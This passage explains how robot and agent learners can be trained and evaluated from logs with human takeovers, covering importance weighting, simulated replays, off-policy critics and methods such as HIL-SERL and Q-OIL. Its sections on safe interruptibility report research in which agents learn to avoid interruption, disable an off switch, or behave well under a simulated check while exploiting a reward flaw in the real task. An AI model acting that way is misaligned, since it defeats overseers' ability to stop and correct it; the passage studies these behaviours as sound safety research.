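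*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) replaces some of the fixed weights with scores from a learned critic, but the critic must also handle mixed data.

### Why these weights can't show how the agent does alone

Korkmaz and Bıyık call the weights in IWR and Sirius heuristics, and the raised path shows why. Of the 1,000 steps in the log, 10% are at the edge. IWR gives half the weight to the 99 takeovers, 90 of which are at the edge, and half to the 901 untouched steps, ten of which are. The edge's share of the training weight is then

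$$0.5 \times \frac{90}{99} + 0.5 \times \frac{10}{901} = 46\%.$$

This reweighting helps with copying because the overseer's actions now account for 99% of the weight at the edge instead of 90%, so the robot's own mistakes there hardly matter. But if engineers used the same weights to estimate the success rate at the edge, they would get 99%, compared with 92% from the unweighted log and 20% for the robot alone.

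Liu and colleagues derive $P^*(c)/P(c)$ from importance sampling, the standard way to reweight a sample from one distribution so that it represents another. Their arithmetic is correct, but they chose the target distribution because it trains good policies, and it differs from the distribution of states the agent would visit on its own.

### Weighting by the chance of being left alone

To estimate how the robot does alone, the weights have to go the other way. The overseer leaves it alone on only 10% of edge visits, so each untouched visit has to stand for ten. In general, an untouched step gets the weight

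$$\frac{1}{1-g(s)}.$$

Inverse-probability weighting gives each untouched step a weight of 10 at the edge and 1.01 in the centre. The ten edge steps count as 100 and the 891 centre steps as 900, which restores the original proportions.

On average, two of the ten untouched edge visits succeed, so the estimate at the edge is 20%, as it should be. But it rests on ten outcomes, and its standard error is

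$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{10}} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 percentage points. About one such log in nine would contain no successes at all, and about one in eight would suggest a success rate of 40% or more. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 untouched edge visits, or about 40,000 steps of supervised walking.

The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, summarizes the loss as the number of equally weighted steps that would be about as informative. It is 524 for the 901 untouched steps because ten of them have such large weights.

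If the overseer always steps in at the edge, $1-g$ is 0 and there are no agent data there to weight. This is a failure of overlap, and more data from the same overseer won't fix it. Robot-gated systems with a strict cut-off have the same problem, even though their gating function is known exactly. Where a failure would be harmless, engineers could have the software skip a random 10% of its requests for help. The agent data from each skipped request would then have a known weight of 10.

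Weighting also can't correct for a hidden cause such as ice. In a medical simulation from *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), weights based on the recorded inputs made no difference to the predictions, while weights that also used the hidden cause improved them substantially.

In practice, weights may remove only part of the bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines a score for language models' written reasoning that uses only problems the model answered correctly. The score for all problems was 0.507. Weighting correct answers by the inverse of their estimated probability of being correct gave 0.564, which closed 23% of the gap between the correct-only score and the score for all problems. A more flexible estimate of the probabilities closed 34%.

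### Importance weights for the mixture policy

A real episode can involve many decisions by the overseer, so the weights have to cover all of them.

Start with a single step. Let $f(a)$ be something we want to average over the agent's choices, such as the chance of success after action $a$. The log contains actions from the mixture policy, so we multiply and divide by its probabilities:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s)\, f(a) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s)}\, f(a).$$

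The right-hand side is an average over the log in which each action has the importance weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s)}{g(s)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s) + (1-g(s))\,\pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the overseer takes over with probability 0.9 and there are two possible actions. The human chooses "step back" with probability 0.9, and the agent with probability 0.05. If the log shows "step back", the weight is

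$$\frac{0.05}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.05}{0.815} \approx 0.06.$$

For "carry on", the agent's most likely action, the weight is $0.95/0.185 \approx 5.1$. The log contains far too many steps back, and the weights correct the proportions.

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The response probabilities are the same whichever policy is acting, so they cancel in the ratio between the two policies, and the episode's weight is the product of its step weights. Ten steps back in a row have a combined weight of about $10^{-12}$, so the episode provides almost no evidence about the agent.

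Almost all the information is in episodes that the log is very unlikely to contain. The agent alone would carry on ten times in a row in 60% of episodes. Under the mixture policy, this happens about once in 21 million episodes, and each such episode has a weight of about 13 million. The estimate is still correct on average, but for nearly every log it would be far from the truth.

The number of steps with a high takeover rate matters more than episode length. If the overseer takes over at random on 1% of steps, about 37% of 100-step episodes have no takeover, and inverse-probability weighting gives each of these a weight of only 2.7.

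If the log flags takeovers, the simplest choice is inverse-probability weighting, which gives takeovers a weight of 0 and untouched steps a weight of $1/(1-g)$. Mixture weights make better use of the data because they also count takeovers in which the overseer did what the agent might have done. In the two-action example, 1,000 logged decisions are equivalent to about 205 equally weighted ones with mixture weights, compared with 100 using untouched steps alone.

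Neither weight can help in the junction example where the overseer takes over whenever the agent fails to brake, because the log contains no examples of failing to brake.

### Clipping and shorter products

The usual remedy for extreme weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit itself. This makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards situations where the overseer rarely stepped in.

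On the path, the robot alone would fail from 8% of all the positions it visits, because 10% are at the edge and it fails from 80% of those. The choice of limit changes the estimate considerably:

| Weight at the edge | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 (no clipping) | 8.0% |
| 5 | 4.2% |
| 1.01 | 0.9% |

The last row is a plausible case. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) uses similar weights for price data and clips them at the 95th percentile. Only 1.1% of the untouched steps on the path are at the edge, so that rule would cut the weight of those edge steps from 10 to 1.01 and remove almost the entire correction. Dangerous states are usually rare and heavily supervised, so a fixed percentile is a poor choice for takeover data.

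Another option is per-decision importance sampling, which multiplies fewer weights together. The robot's later choices can't affect a reward it has already received, so using only the weights up to step $t$ for a reward at step $t$ adds no bias. But if the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as in many robot tasks, the product is as long as before.

A more drastic shortcut uses only the weight of the current step. This corrects the choice of action in each state but not how often each state appears, which still depends on the mixture policy. Suppose the overseer rescues the robot over nine steps and the robot takes the tenth by itself. The tenth step gets a weight near 1, although the robot would almost never have reached that state alone.

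*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) gives a limit on how different the two sets of states can be:

$$\lVert d_{\text{mix}} - d_{\text{agent}} \rVert_1 \le \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_{\text{human}} - \pi_{\text{agent}} \rVert_1.$$

Here $\beta$ is the takeover rate, weighted toward states where the human and the agent disagree. The left side is at most 2, its value when the two distributions have no states in common. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average difference of 0.5 between the policies, the bound is about 0.5 when $\beta = 0.01$. When $\beta = 0.05$, it is about 2.5, which is above the maximum and therefore uninformative. Single-step weights are therefore easier to justify when takeovers are rare.

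A third approach weights each state-action pair by $d_{\text{agent}}(s,a)/d_{\text{mix}}(s,a)$, which compares how often the agent alone and the human-agent mix reach state $s$ and take action $a$. This avoids the long product, but it requires estimating how often the agent alone would reach each state, and much of that information is missing from the log.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) compares the three unbiased versions. Under mild conditions, the variance with whole-episode weights grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With state-based weights, it can grow only with the square of the length. However, shorter products don't always reduce the variance. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with whole-episode weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and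 0.32 with exact state-based weights, because errors at different steps can cancel or reinforce each other.

*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) proposes computing importance weights without the states where the choice of action has little effect on the return. That should help with long stretches of routine behaviour, but the most extreme takeover weights probably come from states where the choice matters a great deal.

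### Estimating the gating function

All the weights that correct for takeovers require $g$, which is unknown when the overseer is human. Engineers have to estimate it from the log, along with the human's action probabilities if they use the mixture formula.

Estimating $g$ from the same log can give smaller errors than using the true $g$. Suppose the true takeover rate at the edge is 90%, but the overseer steps in on 93 of 100 visits. With the true weight of 10, the seven visits without a takeover count as only 70. The estimated rate of 93% gives each a weight of 14.3, so together they count as 100. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimated probabilities often gave smaller errors than the true ones for this reason.

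This correction for chance doesn't help if the model of the overseer leaves out something important. In the data from Teegavarapu and colleagues, takeovers followed a loss of progress over several steps, so a gating function based only on the current state could give the wrong weights. Hanna and colleagues found that using recent history in the estimate could reduce the error further with large samples, even when the true policy depended only on the current state. With a small log, though, a model that uses history has to estimate more from the same few takeovers.

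The model's takeover probabilities must be calibrated, but it doesn't have to predict individual takeovers well. If it gives each of 1,000 steps a 10% probability of takeover, about 100 of them should lead to takeovers. Whatever decides which ones must also have no effect on how the robot would have done alone.

### Simulating what would have happened

Engineers can avoid extreme weights by rerunning takeovers in a simulator without the overseer to see what the agent would have done. On the path, rerunning the 90 edge takeovers would increase the number of outcomes from ten to 100 and reduce the standard error from 13 percentage points to 4. This method would work even if the overseer had stepped in every time, but the simulator must reproduce each situation accurately, including any ice.

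Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, has used this method on public-road data. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, cover 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator ready to take over, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. For each takeover, they proceeded as follows:

1. They started a simulation from the car's recorded position and motion and ran the same version of the driving software to see what the car would have done.
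2. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it would have, they replaced that recorded path with a model of how a person would react.

The third step is necessary because other people responded to what the operator did. For example, if the software slows for a pedestrian and the operator speeds up again, the driver behind has no reason to brake. Replaying that driver's recorded path behind a car that keeps slowing would produce a false collision.

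More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so counting every takeover as a failure would have been badly wrong, although many of these takeovers had nothing to do with safety. Simulations of the takeovers still produced 29 of the 47 collisions and minor contacts in the data, while the other 18 were actual events. Five of the eight most serious were simulated, and a log of actual collisions would have missed them.

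The results depend on the models of other road users. In one case, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the car's driver was impaired and would not swerve, so the simulation ended in a collision. They also used a single predicted reaction for each person, although real reaction times vary. They call such simulations informative but not definitive. The simulations cover only a few seconds, but simulating a robot that has dropped a mug might require a much longer run with accurate contact physics.

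Software agents are easier to replay because a program can save and restore their whole environment. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents' Last Doubt* with language-model agents that use software tools in a simulated environment. At 1,036 decision points, they copied the environment once for each type of action available, such as asking the user, searching or making an irreversible change. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that action for one turn, then let it finish the task by itself. This gave 3,115 outcomes, most of which an ordinary log would have lacked.

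When the replay process was repeated three times with only the random seed changed, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points (48%), even though the model's random sampling was turned off. The action that worked best on average across all the decision points stayed the same, so the replays were more reliable in aggregate than individually. Each action had only one replay per run, and several would give a better estimate of its value.

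A second experiment went wrong because the replays stopped too early. To save time, Liu, Jiao and colleagues cut each one off after a fixed number of turns, but the scoring program gave zero to any conversation that hadn't ended naturally. Handing over to a human was the only action that ended the conversation by itself, so it was the only one that could score above zero. The software they trained on these scores handed over in all 6,771 test decisions. Running every replay to its natural end would fix this but take longer.

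## Learning values off-policy from shared control

Reweighting a log corrects for having the wrong mix of human and agent actions. A critic can often learn without reweighting, because a Q-value already refers to one action in one state. A robot that steps back from the edge of a path ends up in the same place whether the human or the agent chose the step, so the critic can learn from either. But the critic's training target also includes the value of the next state, which depends on who acts there.

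### Three choices for the next action

Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The critic moves its estimate for $a$ towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a').$$

Three learning rules differ only in the next action, $a'$:

- Sarsa uses the action that the robot or the human actually took next.
- Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value.
- Safe Sarsa draws the next action from the robot's own policy, even if the human was in control.

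Suppose the robot at the edge can either carry on, which gets it to the goal 20% of the time, or step back, which always does. At this stage of training it always tries to carry on, but on 90% of visits the overseer takes over and makes it step back. Without a discount, Sarsa values the edge at 0.92, the success rate in the log. Safe Sarsa values it at 0.20, the robot's current success rate without the overseer. Q-learning values it at 1, the success rate of a robot that has learned to step back.

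Sarsa is an on-policy method, so it learns the value of the policy that produced the data. Here that policy is a mixture of the human's and the robot's, so the values it learns depend on how often the overseer steps in. The values Q-learning learns don't depend on this, because it is off-policy and can learn about one policy from another's data.

Q-learning's value of 1 helps the robot learn what to do, but it doesn't justify leaving the robot unsupervised now. It also depends on the robot being able to do what the human did. If the overseer rescues the robot by lifting it off the path, no command to its motors could have the same effect.

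### Learning to avoid the overseer

Unlike rescues, which make Sarsa's values too high, other takeovers make them too low. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although its engineers would prefer it to fetch the boxes from outside.

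The proof uses a smaller example with two states and a discount of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total, or move to the second and earn 1 per step, which is worth 2. Suppose that on half the steps in the second state, a human sends the agent back without a reward. Moving there is then worth only 1.6, so Sarsa learns to stay put. Q-learning still learns to move, because it computes its targets as if the agent will be free to take the best action next.

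Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under several conditions:

- There are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and rewards are bounded.
- The learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.
- The agent gradually stops exploring, but human and agent together still try every action in every state infinitely often.
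- The system sometimes ignores the human. The chance that it obeys a takeover signal must rise to 1, but slowly enough to leave room for exploration.

The last condition is demanding for a physical robot. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof's requirements, the robot obeys the signal with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit to a state. If the overseer signals on every visit to the edge, the robot ignores about 200 of the first 10,000 signals and, at its original success rate, would fall about 160 times. A fall that destroyed the robot would also break the first condition, since the robot could never return to the path.

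Even then, exploration is slow. With two actions and a matching exploration schedule, the robot would try the action it currently rates lower only about five times in those 10,000 visits, not counting the human's actions.

The proofs assume that takeovers depend only on the current state, but real overseers seem to respond to several seconds of lost progress. Orseau and Armstrong note that most of their results don't need this assumption, because a takeover that depends on history changes who acts but not how the environment responds.

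They also prove that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible in general, but that Safe Sarsa, which changes Sarsa's next action, is safely interruptible under the same conditions. Deleting the interrupted episodes would be easier, but they warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias.

### Which action gets the credit

These results require the log to record the action that the robot carried out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses agents whose chosen action can differ from the executed one. In its version of Q-learning, each outcome updates the value of the executed action. If the log recorded the agent's original choice instead, the override would look like part of the environment, and the learned values would account for it.

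On the path, the robot proposes carrying on at every visit to the edge. If the log credits that proposal with whatever happens next, carrying on appears to succeed 92% of the time, because the overseer quietly replaced it on 90% of visits. The value of arriving at the edge then comes out as follows:

| Learning rule | Log credits the executed action | Log credits the robot's proposal |
|---|---|---|
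| Sarsa | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Safe Sarsa | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.92 |

The critic should train on the executed actions, even if the log also records actions that were not executed. Crediting the unexecuted actions with the outcomes undoes the benefit of off-policy learning.

Langlois and Everitt compared four learning methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent gets a small reward for drinking whisky, which makes many of its later moves random. The methods include ordinary Sarsa, which they call "empirical", a safe version they call "virtual", and an evolution strategy, which searches for whole policies with a high total reward.

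| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

These are the most likely choices after training, although some runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it. Agents trained with methods that ignored overrides left the off switch alone, but they also ignored how the whisky would affect them. To get the right behaviour in both cases, engineers must treat the two kinds of override differently. They could credit the executed action when a human steps in, and the chosen action when the robot's own hardware garbles a command, so that the robot learns to avoid damage.

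Virtual Sarsa is on-policy in that it evaluates the agent's own current policy, but it behaved like Q-learning here. Langlois and Everitt conclude that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict how an agent adapts to overrides. Which next action the method uses in its update target is a better predictor.

In a third test, a supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. This agent earned less reward, but its behavior made the flaw easy to find.

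### Actions that the log doesn't cover

If the overseer takes over every time the agent reaches the edge, the agent can't learn what happens when it continues, whatever learning rule it uses. Engineers usually fill such gaps by making the agent occasionally act at random. Langlois and Everitt point out that this doesn't guarantee the missing data under supervision, because the overseer can override the random actions too.

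A neural network will still produce a value for the missing action, based on whatever similar cases it has seen. The learning rule then tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions at the edge all have a true value of 0.2, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.35 on average, and Q-learning passes that value back to earlier states. Methods that draw the next action from the robot's policy have a similar problem, because training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates.

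An agent acting alone would try an action that its critic overvalues, get a poor result and correct the estimate. An overseer who steps in first prevents that correction. The critic's errors are therefore likely to last longest in the states with the most takeovers, which are usually the dangerous ones.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, saw overestimation of this kind grow until training became unstable. They wanted an ordinary off-policy algorithm to learn from new experience and a fixed set of recordings together. Their method, RLPD, does this with a few changes:

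- Half of each training batch comes from new experience and half from the recordings.
- Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the critic, so that its output can't exceed a limit set by the weights of its last layer, however unfamiliar the action.
- A group of critics, ten by default, replaces the usual two. Each target uses one randomly chosen critic or the lower estimate from two. This reduces overfitting when the system makes many training updates per step of experience.

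To show what the normalisation does, Ball and colleagues trained a small network with and without it to predict how far points on a circle were from its centre. Outside the circle, the ordinary network's predictions grew without limit, while the normalised network's stayed bounded.

Layer normalisation had a large effect when data were scarce. On a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, with only the 22 human demonstrations kept from 500 recordings, RLPD still beat the best earlier method, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the tasks. Taking the lower of two estimates was less reliable and made performance worse on a large maze and a simulated humanoid.

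Takeover data are narrow in much the same way as those 22 demonstrations, so RLPD is a sensible starting point. But the normalisation only stops extreme errors. If a success is worth 1, it still allows an estimate of 0.92 for a state that is really worth 0.20. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) notes that limited coverage can also have the opposite effect, making policies trained on the recordings too conservative, so that they explore badly.

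### How HIL-SERL mixes human and agent data

HIL-SERL builds on RLPD, but its store of human data grows during training. The store starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and gains a copy of every takeover step.

Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,500 steps, and online training has added 20,000 more, of which 2,000 are takeovers. Takeovers are 10% of the online steps but 27% of the training samples. Demonstrations and takeovers together make up 55% of the samples.

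For the arm's movements, the target for HIL-SERL's critic uses a next action selected in the same way as in Safe Sarsa. A separate critic for the gripper, which can only open, close or stay as it is, uses the next action with the highest estimated value, as in Q-learning. Extra human samples make the network fit the values of the human's actions more closely, but with enough data and a flexible enough network, they don't change the values it converges to.

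The developers' warning about overestimation after long rescues suggests that these conditions don't always hold in practice.

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation policies averaged 49.7% success. Most were trained with HG-DAgger, using as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers, but the policies for two tasks unsuited to takeovers were trained only on demonstrations.

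The researchers also trained the system without takeovers, giving it 200 demonstrations instead. This version succeeded 48% of the time at inserting a memory card, 0% at assembling a car dashboard and 100% at flipping an object in a pan. The full system scored 100% on all three tasks. Takeovers clearly helped with the memory card and the dashboard. The pan result provides little evidence about their value, because that task was one of the two where takeovers were impractical.

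By the end of training, the overseers no longer had to take over on the tasks for which the researchers plotted takeover rates. The new data then showed the results of the robot's own actions, and this would have corrected many of the critic's earlier errors. A project that stops while the overseer still handles the hardest moments doesn't get this correction. Its success rate during training can also be misleading. The researchers say HG-DAgger's training curves probably overstate what its policies could do alone, because many of the successes depended on frequent takeovers.

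### Pooled results in π*0.6

Some systems allow values to include the effects of human rescues in exchange for simpler training. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pretrained robot model from Physical Intelligence. Its single value function is trained on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and takeovers, and predicts how long the robot still needs to finish the task.

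This value function learns from the return of each recorded episode, and its target contains no next action. It therefore estimates the value under the mixture of humans and robots that collected the data. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy critic would be better in principle, but they found their value function simple and highly reliable.

The method uses the values to calculate each recorded action's advantage, which is the reward over the next $N$ steps plus the value of the state at the end, minus the value of the state at the start. The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input that labels each action's advantage as high or low. After training, engineers set this input to "high" to get the better behaviour.

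Reducing the advantage to two labels can hide some of the inflation from rescues. If we use success rates as values and set the cut-off at 0, drifting from the centre of the path to the edge has an advantage of 0.92 − 1 = −0.08. The true advantage for the robot alone is −0.80, but both are labelled "low". At the edge, the advantage is 0.20 − 0.92 = −0.72 for carrying on and +0.08 for stepping back, so those labels are also correct.

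The labels are wrong when rescues make the worse of two states look better. In an earlier example, the logged success rate was 73% one step in from the edge and 92% at the edge, because the overseer was much more likely to intervene at the edge. Moving to the edge then has an advantage of +0.19 and the label "high", although the robot's own chance of success falls from 70% to 20%. The real value function measures time, so a slow rescue would lower the edge's value and might prevent this mistake, but a quick rescue wouldn't.

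The whole method more than doubled tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. These results come from combining takeovers, solo attempts and outcome labels, so they don't show how much the rescues distorted the values.

### Q-OIL's two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied real overseers and found that their actions were often poor examples to copy, but pointed the robot in a more useful direction than random exploration would. Their method, Q-OIL, therefore uses takeovers as hints about what to explore, adding a small bonus, $b$, to the reward on every takeover step.

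Each stored step contains the state, the executed action, the task reward, the bonus if there was one, and the next state. A separate store holds the human's actions. Two critics then learn from the same steps. The task critic ignores the bonus, and its target is

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')\big].$$

The optimistic critic includes the bonus for the current step:

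$$r + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{takeover}] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')\big].$$

Finally, the policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q_{\text{opt}}(s, a)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\big[\ln \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)\big].$$

The second term is behavioural cloning on the takeovers, with a weight $\lambda$ of about 0.1.

Both targets end with the task critic's estimate, so the bonus on one step never enters the value of the step before. Suppose a rescue from the edge takes 20 steps and $b = 0.025$, the usual setting. If the optimistic critic's targets used its own estimate instead, the bonuses could add up along the rescue to 20 × 0.025 = 0.5. Reaching the edge might then be worth 1.5 and staying in the centre only 1, so the robot would learn to drift. With two critics, the bonus adds 0.025 to the value of each of the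 human's actions without making the drift more valuable.

The size of the bonus limits the harm from a poor human action. With a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 0.025 can outweigh a detour of two or three steps near the goal, or about seven steps when the goal is 100 steps away. A bonus this small shouldn't make a serious mistake look attractive.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself as takeovers become rarer, leaving no lasting bias. But the average bonus for a particular action fades only if the robot takes that action too. If the log contains 10 examples of the human stepping back and 90 of the robot doing so, the average bonus for that action falls to 0.0025. If only the human steps back, the average stays at 0.025, even if those steps are a tiny part of the training data. The cloning term doesn't fade either, because its weight is fixed.

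### How well Q-OIL works

The grid-world test used a fixed start and goal and an overseer who sometimes made mistakes. A single critic spread the bonus to every state the agent had visited. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal, and the agent followed them there.

The same thing happened on three simulated robot-arm tasks, where Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. Success fell as the bonus grew with one critic but stayed stable with two. The second critic therefore matters most with large bonuses and may make less difference at 0.025. They simulated the overseers with the rule based on lost progress.

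When four people oversaw six methods on simulated tasks, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest takeovers. On a real robot arm that had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg, its success rate was 10–50% higher than that of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the real-arm training, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts.

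The most demanding tests used two arms and a large pretrained model. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained the model on 25 demonstrations per task and then froze it. A small second policy learned to adjust the model's actions, using either Q-OIL or BC+RL, which is Q-OIL with the bonus set to 0.

| Task | Test episodes | Success, BC+RL | Success, Q-OIL | Human control in training, BC+RL | Human control in training, Q-OIL |
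|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods were much better than the original model at picking up the bottle and handing over the test tube. Q-OIL's advantage was in the last part of each task, such as stretching the pocket open and inserting the bottle.

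Chance in testing can't plausibly explain 15 successes against none in 30 attempts. It could explain 7 against 3 in 10 attempts, since a gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time if the two policies were equally good. Each result also seems to come from a single training run per method, so differences between runs could account for some of either gap. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus well, and Q-OIL succeeded more often with less human control in both cases. On the backpack task, it had 17 takeovers during training, against 36 for BC+RL.

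### Biases that remain

The methods remove different parts of the distortion:

| Method | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | Nothing specific to takeovers | Values that rise or fall with the takeover rate |
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | The direct effect of the human acting next | Missing results where the human always steps in |
| RLPD | Extreme values for unfamiliar actions | Moderate errors and missing results |
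| HIL-SERL | The effect of the human acting next, and the rarity of human examples | Too few of the robot's own results in heavily supervised states |
| π*0.6 | Some inflation, by reducing advantages to two labels | Rescues in the values, and wrong labels where they reverse the order of states |
| Q-OIL | The spread of the takeover bonus to earlier mistakes | A small preference for human actions, good or bad, and missing results |

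Off-policy learning also can't help when the reward comes from the takeover. Luo and colleagues run RLPD on all of RLIF's data, but the critic also has to learn the penalty before each takeover. If the overseer is nervous, the critic will still learn a low value for the safe bridge. RIFT, by Pronovost and colleagues, has the same limitation. The main benefit of its off-policy algorithm is that it can reuse old human data, which is expensive to collect.

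None of these methods removes confounding either. In the example with hidden ice, Safe Sarsa would still value the robot's own action at 0.40 instead of 0.20.
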